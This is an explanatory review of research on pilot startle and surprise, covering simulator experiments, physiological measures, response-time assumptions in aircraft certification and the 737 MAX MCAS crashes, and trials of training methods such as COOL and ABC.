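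Pilots performed worse when the event was unexpected, but the engine failure and the stall seem to have caused trouble in different ways. During the unexpected engine failure, the pilots' hearts beat faster, their pupils widened and their attention narrowed, which fits an aroused pilot who looks at too little. Kinney interprets the heart rates and pupils as signs of startle. During the unexpected stall, the pilots' eye movements suggested that they had not recognised what was happening, which fits a pilot who still has the wrong frame.

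Poor performance was not associated with higher arousal, which is evidence against fear being the main cause of the errors, though a simulator may not frighten people enough to test this. Kinney also found no significant differences in performance between students, intermediate pilots and commercial pilots. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience protects pilots from surprise, but none of the groups may have had much practice at being surprised.

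A more direct design would compare how pilots handle the same emergency when they are told about it in advance, when they are only surprised, and when they are both startled and surprised. *Evaluating Scenarios That Can Startle and Surprise Pilots* (2020) reports early results from 15 pilots who flew emergencies of these kinds. Their performance differed between conditions, but the researchers needed more data to tell whether the differences were significant.

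### Eight flights and a spoken-number task

The March 2026 study by Chen and colleagues is the fullest attempt to separate startle from surprise in professional pilots. Twenty-six pilots, 14 of them captains, each flew alone on eight short flights around Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in a moving simulator set up as a Piper Seneca, a light twin-engined aircraft. They averaged about 8,600 flying hours, ranging from 280 to 25,500.

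As the pilots flew, they heard numbers from 0 to 9 over a headset, one every 2.5 seconds, and pressed a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. The speed and accuracy of their responses to this secondary task show how much mental capacity flying left free. The researchers told the pilots that flying always came first. They scored responses to the ten numbers after each event, a period of 28 seconds, and took the difference between these scores and the pilot's results in a test on the runway. In half of the flights, they also played numbers at another time so that the start of the task would not signal the event.

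After each flight, the pilots rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| Event | Startle | Surprise | Extra reaction time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure after take-off | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 s | −30 |
| Flap stuck on one side | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.33 s | −13 |
| Cargo slides towards the tail | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.33 s | −13 |
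| False stall warning | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 s | −10 |
| Main flight display turns black | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 s | −2 |
| Lightning strike | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 s | −5 |
| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 s | −2 |
| Normal landing | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.09 s | −2 |

The first three events disturbed the aircraft's motion, and the pilots had to correct it by hand. That work probably explains much of the slowing on those flights. To remove such differences, Chen and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this form:

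extra reaction time = b₁ × startle + b₂ × surprise + scenario + pilot + error

The scenario term accounts for whatever made one flight harder than another for everyone, and the pilot term accounts for each person's general tendency to slow down. The remaining comparison is mainly between pilots who met the same event but reacted to it differently.

Each extra point of startle went with 49 milliseconds of extra reaction time (b₁ = 0.049 seconds, p = 0.005), or about 0.2 seconds across the four points from the bottom of the scale to the top. The published standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.33 seconds for the whole scale. For surprise, the estimate was 2 milliseconds per point and not significant. The upper end of its confidence interval is about 26 milliseconds per point, so a large increase per point is unlikely. Neither rating was significantly related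 to accuracy.

A delay of a fifth of a second is small next to those that Beringer and Harris measured for autopilot faults, and on its own it would hardly endanger an airliner. But it is an average, and pilots could have been slowed more than that for a short time. If a startled pilot answered the first number half a second late and the other nine on time, the average over ten would rise by only 50 milliseconds. Reaction times peaked at the first number after every event. The accuracy measure was also coarse, since each number counted for ten percentage points and most pilots did well on the easier flights.

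Comparing whole flights gives less support to startle as the main cause. Lightning was the most startling event, scoring about two points above a normal landing. The model's startle effect alone would therefore add roughly 0.1 seconds, but the actual difference was 0.03 seconds. The black display startled pilots much less than lightning did but slowed them slightly more, perhaps because they had to fly by the backup instrument. Across the eight flights, average reaction time was significantly correlated with average surprise (r = 0.72) but not with average startle (r = 0.53). Eight flights are far too few to settle the question, and the more surprising flights were often harder to fly.

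More experienced pilots slowed down less (r = −0.60), in contrast to Kinney's result. However, age and flying hours were so closely correlated in this group that their effects are hard to separate. The scoring also subtracts each pilot's runway time, so a pilot who was already slow on the runway could appear resilient.

### Why the false stall warning kept disrupting the task

In the false-warning flight, a bird hit the angle-of-attack sensor at 800 feet and set off a stall alarm and the stick shaker. The aircraft was flying normally and the pilot did not have to correct anything. Pilots still answered the numbers slowly for all 28 seconds, as they did on the flights where they had to struggle to control the aircraft. Their reaction times recovered quickly after the lightning and the black display.

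Chen and colleagues think the reason may be that the warning kept sounding. The noise may have made the numbers harder to hear, or the alarm may have kept the pilots tense, because a stall at 800 feet would be very dangerous. The pilots may also have kept checking their speed and attitude to decide whether the alarm was false, as they should have. Disruption from this checking would be an effect of surprise rather than startle, and it could continue long after the flinch.

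The data do not show which of these explanations is right. The researchers plotted the pattern over time but did not test it statistically, and once they adjusted for startle and surprise ratings, reaction times on the false-warning flight were not significantly slower than on a normal take-off. Nobody knows how much longer the disruption would have lasted, because the measurements ended. A follow-up could silence the alarm after five seconds in half of the flights. If reaction times then recovered, the noise would be the likely cause. If they stayed slow, the pilots were probably still worried or still working out what had happened.

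If a continuing alarm slows a pilot's response to single spoken digits, it could plausibly also make what a colleague says harder to take in. The copilots of flight 447 had to talk to each other over a continuous stall warning.

### How far to trust the difference

Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025) got a different result in *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity*. According to Chen and colleagues, people in that laboratory study did a single mental task and showed no impairment after a startle, and they did slightly better when the task was demanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who feel no threat and have only one thing to do can make up for the disruption. This is plausible and fits the older finding that tracking sometimes improved after the first few seconds. Moderate arousal may help performance and strong arousal may hurt it, as Thackray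 also proposed. But almost any result would fit this idea unless researchers say beforehand how much arousal is too much.

Weak threat also limits the simulator studies. Chen's pilots knew they could not be hurt, and their average startle rating was not much above the midpoint of the scale for any event. The effect of a real emergency could therefore be much larger than 0.2 seconds. It might also differ in kind, for instance if a terrified pilot stops responding altogether, and extrapolating from mild reactions would not reveal this.

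A more basic problem is that a high startle rating may reflect stress more than a flinch, since two of the six statements ask about fear or anger and about stress or frustration. Pilots also filled in the questionnaire after the flight, so those who had struggled might have reported more startle because struggling had made them more stressed. Mental slowness would then contribute to high startle ratings as well as result from startle.

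The surprise questionnaire, by contrast, covers only whether the pilot had expected the event, not whether the pilot could explain it. A black screen is unexpected, but its meaning is clear. Chen and colleagues accept that their events may not have been complex enough to demand much reframing. This is probably the best explanation for why the study found no effect of surprise, and it means that the study provides little evidence about a crew like that of flight 447, whose instruments contradicted one another.

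Other evidence on surprise has the same limitation. In a laboratory experiment, researchers suddenly reversed the screen's colours while people did a computer task resembling a pilot's work. This surprised them but did not affect their performance, whereas an expected loud noise made them less accurate on a radio task. However, the colour change did not alter what participants needed to do next.

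The number task also measures spare mental capacity, whereas Landman and colleagues scored the stall recovery. A pilot can respond to numbers at normal speed while misunderstanding what the aircraft is doing. Startle may mostly slow pilots down, while surprise may mostly lead them to take wrong actions, but no experiment has yet measured both speed and errors while varying startle and surprise separately.

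Having pilots fly alone could have biased Chen's results in either direction. A second pilot can take over some of the work and point out mistakes, but also adds conversation and can spread alarm. The study doesn't show which would matter more.

### Heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size

Physical measurements avoid some of the problems with questionnaires, but none of the common ones measures startle or surprise alone. Heart rate is the most useful in the first few seconds. In the 1983 radar experiment, Thackray and Touchstone found that it rose immediately after the loud noise and dipped slightly after the quiet one. A dip is typical when something catches a person's attention without startling them. Later, heart rate is much harder to interpret because effort and worry also raise it.

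Skin conductance rises with arousal whatever the cause, and in the same experiment it rose about equally after the loud and quiet noises. Pupils widen with startle, surprise and mental effort. They also respond to light, so a flash of lightning or a screen going dark would change their size regardless of what the pilot felt. Chen and colleagues relied on ratings alone and recommend adding physiological measures in future studies. Recording the activity of the muscles that make the eyes blink would probably help most, because the blink is part of the startle reflex.

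Combining several physiological signals may distinguish startle from surprise better than using one. Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, reused recordings from the reversed-screen experiment to train computer models on heart activity, blood flow at the ear, breathing and skin conductance. The best models distinguished startle from surprise with 85.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the models also had to identify a calm period before the event, the best accuracy was 74.9 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

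These figures come from only 17 recordings of each kind, from people with no flying experience. Each test set would have held about seven startle and surprise recordings, so one more mistake would lower the score by about 14 percentage points. The noise always counted as startle and the reversed screen always as surprise, so the models may have learned to tell a noise from a changed screen rather than startle from surprise. Sharma and colleagues have not yet tested their models on events that cause both reactions, as a stall warning can.

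## Reaction times assumed in aircraft certification

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show what would happen if a system failed. For many failures, that depends on what the pilots do, so engineers have to assume how soon they will respond. American guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a failure that Boeing had assessed with assumptions of this kind, killing 346 people.

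### From a response time to a hazard rating

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways a function can fail, work out the effect of each failure if the pilots respond as assumed, and rate that effect minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how improbable the manufacturer must make the failure. In Boeing's safety documents for the 737 MAX, the limit was 10⁻³ for one minor failure and 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one.

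A fault that steadily pushes the nose down may count as major if the pilot stops it after four seconds, with a small loss of height and some extra work. The same fault could be catastrophic if the pilot takes 15 seconds. The "major" rating for iced pitot probes on the A330 also relied on pilots' training.

The rating also affects how closely anyone examines the design. Engineers can work forwards from a component's failure to its effects, or backwards from a bad outcome to its possible causes. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, explains that manufacturers generally have to do these analyses only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. If an optimistic assumption about pilots leads to a lower rating, a design flaw can therefore go undiscovered because nobody has to look for it.

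### The automatic nose-down trim

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS also made the aircraft handle enough like its predecessor that pilots moving to it needed no simulator training.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable tail surface that trims the aircraft. It activated only when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. In the original design, MCAS took that measurement from a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could activate it in normal flight. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released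 the switches.

The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so the nose-down movement after a time t was

movement = 0.27° × t

At this rate, the stabiliser moves about 0.8 degrees in three seconds and 1.1 in four. Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees, which takes just over two seconds. In 2016 it extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the limit was 2.5 degrees. If the pilot did not use the trim switches, the stabiliser would reach that limit after about nine seconds, having moved more than twice as far as the four-second assumption implied.

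### Boeing's assumptions and tests

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in the normal range of flight as major. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out four of the assumptions behind its assessment:

- pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls;
- doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column, for instance by retrimming;
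- they would follow the emergency procedures they had learned by heart.

The last of these referred to the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, in which pilots turn off the electric trim with two cut-out switches and trim by hand. Boeing thought that pilots might not need it, because pulling back on the column would be enough to control the aircraft.

To test the rating, Boeing had pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots experienced the movement without the other alerts such a fault would cause. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully retrim after each.

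Accounts differ on whether Boeing tested the larger movement. KNKT found that the simulator tests went only to 0.6 degrees, not to 2.5. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the 2016 change and kept its rating. After the crashes, the FAA convened an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR). Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the team found no documented safety analysis of any software version that included the low-speed values. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to update the analysis.

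In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic, according to the U.S. House transportation committee's final report of September 2020. Boeing had not yet extended MCAS to low speeds. The finding was still in an internal "coordination sheet" in June 2018, and the record of a House hearing lists a slide based on that document. One slow response is not enough to establish how often airline pilots would be as slow. But ten seconds is not extreme, since Beringer and Harris had measured median first responses of 12 seconds or more to the subtler autopilot faults.

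### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. A different crew had landed the Lion Air aircraft safely on its previous flight. On all three flights, the left angle-of-attack sensor gave a false high reading.

| | Previous Lion Air flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
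|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor above right sensor | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Alerts | Stick shaker, speed disagreement, altitude disagreement | The same | The same, plus a Master Caution |
| First MCAS activation | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Cut-out switches | Used | Not used | Used, then apparently switched back on |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | 189 people died | 157 people died |

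During take-off, the captain's stick shaker began to warn of an approaching stall, although the displays showed a fairly level aircraft with plenty of speed. The computers also use the angle of attack (AOA) to correct the speed and altitude readings, so the captain's readings differed from the first officer's. An "AOA disagree" message would have pointed to the cause, but Boeing's software showed it only to airlines that had bought an optional indicator, and Lion Air had not. MCAS activated later, after the pilots had raised the flaps.

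On flight 610, the captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds, faster than Boeing had assumed. But KNKT found that he did not use the trim switches until the first MCAS activation had run its full ten seconds. During the second activation, he took eight seconds to use them. KNKT considers this understandable because he was reacting to the weight of the column rather than to MCAS, and pulling back had been enough to counter that weight at first.

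The captain then kept the aircraft under control for several minutes, trimming nose-up after each of more than 20 activations, while the first officer searched for the right checklist. Neither pilot had read about MCAS, because the manuals did not mention it. They tried the unreliable airspeed procedure, in which pilots compare their speeds with a table in steady, trimmed flight, but MCAS prevented this. Air traffic control also gave them eight heading changes, because they had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency.

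The captain handed over the controls without mentioning that he had been trimming constantly. The first officer trimmed only in short bursts. After one activation moved the trim indicator from 5.4 units to 3.4, he brought it back only to 3.6. The force needed on the column reached 103 pounds, and the aircraft dived. Certification guidance allows up to 75 pounds for short periods with both hands.

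The previous crew had pulled back on the column within two or three seconds but needed three minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. An engineer had told them about the aircraft's recent faults, which may have helped. The time allowed for a first response was about right for both Lion Air crews, but Boeing wrongly assumed that a pilot who pulled back promptly would also retrim fully each time, or soon recognise a runaway stabiliser.

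The Ethiopian crew came closer to doing what Boeing expected. According to the NTSB, which relied on the preliminary accident report, they discussed and used the cut-out switches after the second activation. But the stabiliser was still well out of position, so they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact they briefly used the electric trim, which suggests they had restored its power. MCAS activated again five seconds later. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributes the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report gave too little weight to how the crew handled the emergency.

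### Startle or too many alerts

Startle and alert overload would impair these crews in different ways. Startle fades unless the threat continues. Several alerts at once can divide a pilot's attention and point to different procedures for as long as they last, even if the pilot is calm. JATR mentions the two separately, asking how well certification accounts for multiple alarms "along with possible startle effect". The NTSB report never mentions startle, but concludes that Boeing did not adequately consider how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses.

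The Lion Air record fits overload better than startle. The stick shaker, the most startling alert, came at take-off, before MCAS activated. The captain's first response was fast and in the right direction, and he then flew competently for minutes. His short answers, missed calls and trouble holding a heading are typical signs of high workload. The first officer lost control near the end, when the alerts were no longer new. Fear could have contributed to any of this, but the recorders did not measure it.

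The false stall warning may have done harm in both ways. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, one such warning slowed pilots' answers to spoken numbers for as long as the measurements lasted. On the previous Lion Air flight, the stick shaker was active from take-off to the end of the flight.

Comparing Boeing's tests with the accidents cannot show which cause mattered most, because several conditions differed at once. Boeing's pilots faced the trim fault without other alerts and had some idea of what they were testing. The airline pilots faced several alerts with no notice and did not know that MCAS existed. Researchers would have to vary these conditions one at a time to separate their effects. The results would affect the remedy, because designers can remove a misleading alert but can do much less about surprise.

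### Test pilots and airline pilots

JATR argues that a test pilot who knows which fault is coming and how to respond is in a very different position from an airline pilot on a routine flight. The three-second figure appears in FAA guidance from 1968, when pilots had to watch their autopilots constantly. The team found no studies that supported it, but did find some with much longer times, including those of Casner and of Beringer and Harris. Manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so nothing prompted them to ask whether one second was too short.

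The guidance partly allows for test pilots' advantage by having them wait for a prescribed delay before starting the recovery. The flight therefore tests whether the aircraft is still recoverable after that delay, not whether an airline pilot would respond by then or choose the right action. JATR thinks manufacturers were wrong to treat this instruction to test pilots as a prediction of how other pilots would respond.

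Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, and the company used them for all its models. Boeing believed pilots did not need to know why the stabiliser was moving, because the trim wheel beside them would turn, the column would grow heavy and the remedy would be the same whatever the cause. It also expected 737 MAX pilots to have flown the previous model, for which pilots memorised the runaway-stabiliser procedure. This reasoning is sensible for a fault that occurs alone and runs continuously, but MCAS stopped and restarted amid other alerts. The course for pilots moving to the new model did not repeat the procedure, and some pilots, including the Ethiopian first officer, had gone straight to the 737 MAX without flying the previous model.

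The regulators' best defence is the safety record. JATR itself says that the existing standards had served the industry well for decades, and gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. An expert committee that reviewed the FAA's process found it effective but some of its assumptions outdated, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The safety record supports certification as a whole but provides little evidence about the four-second assumption, because most flights never test it.

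There is also no obvious number to replace it with. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) warn that a response time measured in one situation does not generalise well to others. That supports testing each serious failure separately, preferably with airline pilots who do not know what is coming. Even then, the manufacturer can influence the result. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing did so inappropriately when the FAA tested pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure before the aircraft returned to service.

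### Recommendations and changes since 2020

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, and manufacturers to reassess other airliners, considering every alert that could accompany a failure. It asked the FAA to pass this on to foreign regulators, to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and to write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations called for design standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first, and for a requirement to install those systems. The NTSB compared the crashes with Air France 447, whose crew also received many fault messages that did not lead them to the right procedure.

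JATR recommended that the FAA base the pilot response times it assumes on scientific studies that include the effect of surprise, and that manufacturers justify the time they assume for each failure. Test pilots would then wait that long before responding, instead of the standard time.

Congress took up several of these ideas in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Pilot training requirements*, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new or changed airliner must show that it has used realistic pilot response times, supported by test data or other technical evidence and by expert consensus. But this requirement begins only after the FAA has issued certain regulations following an expert review. The section's text was unchanged in April 2026, and it is unclear whether the FAA has issued those regulations.

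Guidance has also changed slowly. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, lists a 2022 memorandum by the European regulator, EASA, on human factors in hazard assessments. EASA also proposed changes that year to its rules on cockpit equipment, and the FAA published draft guidance on safety assessment. GAMA accepts that manufacturers should validate response times with representative pilots and consider surprise, but it would still let them start from a standard figure, and it wants the industry to develop the method. In 2024, Cardosi and colleagues still listed checking manufacturers' assumed response times as a research gap. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reports that the FAA aimed to revise its guidance on reaction times by the end of 2025, but there is no clear sign that it did.

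Airline pilots now have a larger part in approving new aircraft. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA includes pilots of varying experience from American and foreign airlines in its training evaluations. This answers some of the criticism about test pilots, but the evaluations determine how much training pilots need, not how dangerous a failure is. By the time they take place, the manufacturer may already have designed the aircraft around an assumed response time.

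The 737 MAX now depends less on pilots responding quickly. Boeing says that MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column. Since the end of 2022, the law has barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner type unless its alerting system helps the crew decide what to do first, although applications from before the Act are exempt. The U.S. Code also requires airlines to fit approved safety enhancements to every 737 MAX within three years of the FAA certifying the largest version, the 737-10.

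## Trials of training methods and cockpit aids

Airlines can try to reduce the harm from unexpected warnings by training pilots differently, and manufacturers can try to reduce it by changing what the cockpit shows or does. Researchers have tested several kinds of training with airline pilots in simulators, with mixed results. Support for the cockpit changes seems to come more from what went wrong in accidents than from trials.

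### What the rules require, and how to practise a stall

Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and upsets, and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. Earlier training usually stopped at the stall warning. The FAA gives advice on adding startle and surprise to these exercises in advisory circulars, which are not binding.

In Europe, new pilots heading for an airline must take an advanced upset course with at least three hours in a real aircraft. European rules also require airlines to cover startle and surprise in teamwork training, and have done so since 2018, according to *Protect your pilots against startle and surprise* from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). NLR did research behind that requirement and now sells such training.

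Pilots have to learn to react at the first sign of a stall, but to practise recovering from a full stall they may have to fly on through the warnings. Some instructors worry that this teaches pilots to ignore alarms. Landman, Mol and colleagues tested this concern on 40 airline pilots in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* In each of 12 exercises, half the pilots reduced thrust and let the stall develop before recovering, while the others took control of a paused simulator and recovered as soon as it restarted.

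The test was an unannounced stall shortly after take-off, when a gust cut the airspeed while the pilot was looking away to set the autopilot's climb rate. Pilots who had practised flying past the alarms pushed the nose down 2.36 seconds after the gust began, and the others after 2.49 seconds. Based on the published standard errors, flying past alarms is unlikely to have slowed pilots by more than about a quarter of a second.

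Each method seemed to have some advantage. In the surprise test, the pilots who had taken over from a pause pushed the nose down slightly harder and felt less time pressure than the others. But four of them later mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall, while none of the pilots who had watched stalls develop made that mistake. The crew of Northwest's Boeing 727 made the opposite mistake. The simulator result is tentative, because the researchers compared many measures without correcting for the number of tests. All 40 pilots received stall training, so the trial does not show how much either method improves on no stall training.

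### Practising without knowing what will fail

In a 2018 trial reprinted in Landman's thesis, 20 airline pilots flew 14 short practice runs in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. An engine failed or the rudder jammed on every run. For ten of the pilots, the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing, and before each new pair of runs they knew only that something would go wrong. The other ten practised each failure in a single block, and the researchers told them beforehand what would fail and how to respond. Both groups flew for about 30 minutes.

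The main test combined these failures in a new way. The right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. When one engine pulls harder than the other, this aircraft becomes uncontrollable below about 80 knots. The pilots therefore had to work out how to slow down for landing, which they had not practised. They could keep the speed high, or use little power and descend more steeply.

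Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Four pilots in the control group lost control in the air. Three responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse. With groups this small, the true difference could be from about 27 to 86 percentage points, but even 27 points would be a large gain from half an hour of practice.

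The pilots with varied practice were no quicker to notice the engine failure. They named it after 22 seconds on average, and the control group after 20.5. But they handled the aircraft better afterwards and found the events easier to understand. Three of them had lost roll control during practice and may have learned from that, but the difference in landings was still statistically significant without them.

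Landman also tested a surprise unrelated to the practice, in which the displayed airspeed slowly fell below the true speed. The varied group identified the fault after 118 seconds on average and the control group after 136. The published figures give a 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference that runs from the varied group being 15 seconds slower to its being 51 seconds faster, so a useful benefit is possible, but the trial provides little evidence for one. Varied practice probably taught the pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, rather than how to cope with surprise in general.

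### A checklist for the moment after a surprise

Airlines cannot rehearse every failure, so some teach a short routine that pilots can use after any surprise. To test one, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, devised a checklist called COOL:

- Calm down: take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
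- Observe: read out the pitch, speed, bank angle, altitude and vertical speed, and say what the aircraft is doing.
- Outline: work out what the problem is, or at least describe how the aircraft is behaving.
- Lead: make a plan and carry it out.

Twelve airline pilots learned COOL in a ten-minute briefing and practised it in the simulator. Another twelve flew the same practice flights without it. Each pilot then flew alone through four emergencies: a flap stuck on one side, cargo sliding towards the tail, a false stall warning and a falling airspeed reading. The researchers scored the flights against a list of appropriate actions.

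| Average share of criteria met | COOL group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| First actions to keep the aircraft on a safe path | 55% | 78% |
| Identifying the fault | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The checklist improved pilots' later decisions but worsened their first actions. Both differences were statistically significant and about equally large. For example, pilots who had learned COOL were more likely to leave the flaps at a safe setting, or to fly higher in case the aircraft pitched up again. But only eight of the twelve kept the bank angle below 40 degrees when the flap stuck, whereas everyone in the control group did.

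Some pilots began the checklist too early, although the researchers had told them to fly the aircraft first. When the cargo slid back and the nose rose sharply, five of the eight pilots with usable recordings started reading out their instruments before they had recovered. Starting too early may not fully explain the pilots' difficulties, though. Two of the pilots who banked too far after the flap stuck had usable recordings, and neither started reading out the instruments before recovering.

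Pilots who used COOL made better decisions but were no better at diagnosing the problem. No pilot in either group worked out that the cargo had moved, but they could still plan for an aircraft whose nose tended to rise. The checklist may therefore help pilots manage a problem they cannot explain, as the crews who lost their airspeed readings did by holding their cruise attitude.

The checklist did not clearly calm the pilots. The COOL group reported slightly more anxiety and mental effort than the control group, though neither difference was significant. The benefit may have come from the pause or the systematic look at the instruments rather than the breathing, but the trial tested all four steps together and cannot separate their effects.

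Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much time the pilot has. In cruise, a pilot can usually hold the attitude and thrust for half a minute while assessing the situation. Just after take-off, a few seconds of distraction can be fatal. A pilot who has already pulled the nose up must also correct the pitch before using a checklist.

*Easy as ABC* (Piras, Landman and colleagues, 2023) tested a shorter version that puts flying first, "Aviate, Breathe, Check" (ABC), on 25 airline pilots, using the flap and cargo emergencies. ABC had no significant effect on stress, mental effort or the pilots' decisions about the flaps. After the cargo shift, two of the 13 ABC pilots chose the dangerous full-flap setting, compared with five of the 12 in the control group, but the numbers were too small to tell whether ABC had helped. The researchers did not score the pilots' first actions as they had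 for COOL, so it is unknown whether putting "Aviate" first avoids COOL's negative effect on those actions.

Pilots rated ABC as more useful than an earlier group had rated COOL in the cargo emergency, but not in the flap emergency. The groups differed, and the COOL pilots originally answered on a five-point scale instead of a ten-point one, so the comparison is weak evidence that ABC is better.

### What happens when airlines teach these methods

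Unlike the pilots in these trials, airline pilots fly in crews, and an airline has only a few hours for training. EASA commissioned NLR to develop a method that would suit these conditions. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018) describes a technique that NLR developed with the Dutch airline KLM and tested on 44 KLM pilots. The pilots first had to lean back, breathe deeply and check on their colleague. They then called out what they observed, without interpreting it, before deciding what to do.

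The pilots had 90 minutes in a classroom and about an hour of coaching in a simulator. Instructors had usable observations of 19 pilots from before and after the full training. At first, 8 called out what they observed before drawing conclusions, and afterwards 16 did. The number who checked on their colleague rose from 4 to 13. The number who stayed calm and avoided sudden actions fell from 17 to 15, so there was no sign that self-control had improved.

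These gains are hard to attribute to the training alone because the trial had no untrained comparison group, and the emergencies changed from blank displays at the start to a lightning strike at the end. Instructors also scored the behaviour they had just taught. The results show that pilots can learn to call out observations within a few hours, but NLR did not test whether this led to better decisions. Most exercises ended before the crew had finished deciding what to do.

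Few pilots seem to have used the technique when they needed it. Eighteen pilots answered a follow-up questionnaire two months later, and half of them had been startled or surprised in the meantime. Only one had used the technique in response, although 64 per cent of the pilots had said after the training that they would use it. Seven had used it in other circumstances and found it calming.

A trial at the Luxembourg airline Luxair had a similar problem. Pilots watched an eight-minute video about turning the head slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot. The movement was meant to give them an overview and stop them from acting too quickly. In the simulator exercise that followed, 9 of 38 Boeing 737 pilots and 4 of 18 Bombardier Q400 pilots used it. Many of the rest had forgotten it or thought it did not suit the situation. Landman contrasts this with the COOL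 trial, in which pilots received more explanation and practice and almost all of them used the checklist.

A major European airline has used the Reset Method, a version of NLR's technique, since 2017. For *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (2024), Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten of the airline's pilots, seven of them instructors. All were positive about the method. While using it, one crew noticed a warning light they had missed. One pilot asked a colleague how he was and learned that the colleague was badly startled and blamed himself for the event. The pilots often skipped steps, especially tensing and relaxing their muscles, but valued the check on the other pilot.

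That check matters because pilots may not say they are startled. Some interviewed pilots were reluctant to admit it because they feared seeming incompetent. Others said they did not notice their surprise at the time.

Several pilots also felt a strong urge to act immediately. Vlaskamp and colleagues call the result the "startle paradox", in which pilots need the method more as their stress rises but also find it harder to begin. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey, found the same urge among 239 airline pilots. Overall, they felt the method reduced stress and made them better prepared, though some found it hard to fit into urgent procedures such as recovering from an upset.

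These are pilots' own impressions, and people who like a method may remember the occasions when it seemed to work. Neither study compared these pilots' performance with that of pilots who had not learned the method. The low rate of use in NLR's follow-up is probably more informative than the high ratings, though it comes from only nine pilots who had been startled or surprised.

### Whether a scheduled surprise can work

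NLR considers it almost impossible to reproduce real startle and surprise in a simulator, because pilots expect unexpected events there and know that they are safe. Some pilots also know what is coming. At Luxair, 17 of the 38 Boeing 737 pilots had heard about the simulator scenario from colleagues beforehand. The interviews suggest that airlines sometimes remove the surprise themselves, since instructors usually explain upset exercises in advance.

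Researchers can surprise pilots by hiding the purpose of a flight, as Landman and colleagues did in the 2017 stall experiment. An airline probably could not keep doing this for long, and regularly deceiving pilots might damage their trust in the training.

The objection is weaker for varied practice, which only requires pilots to be unsure which failure is coming, so that they have to diagnose it. A pilot who knows that some failure is coming can still practise telling an engine problem from a rudder problem. This seems useful preparation for reframing, even if it does not reduce the shock of a real emergency.

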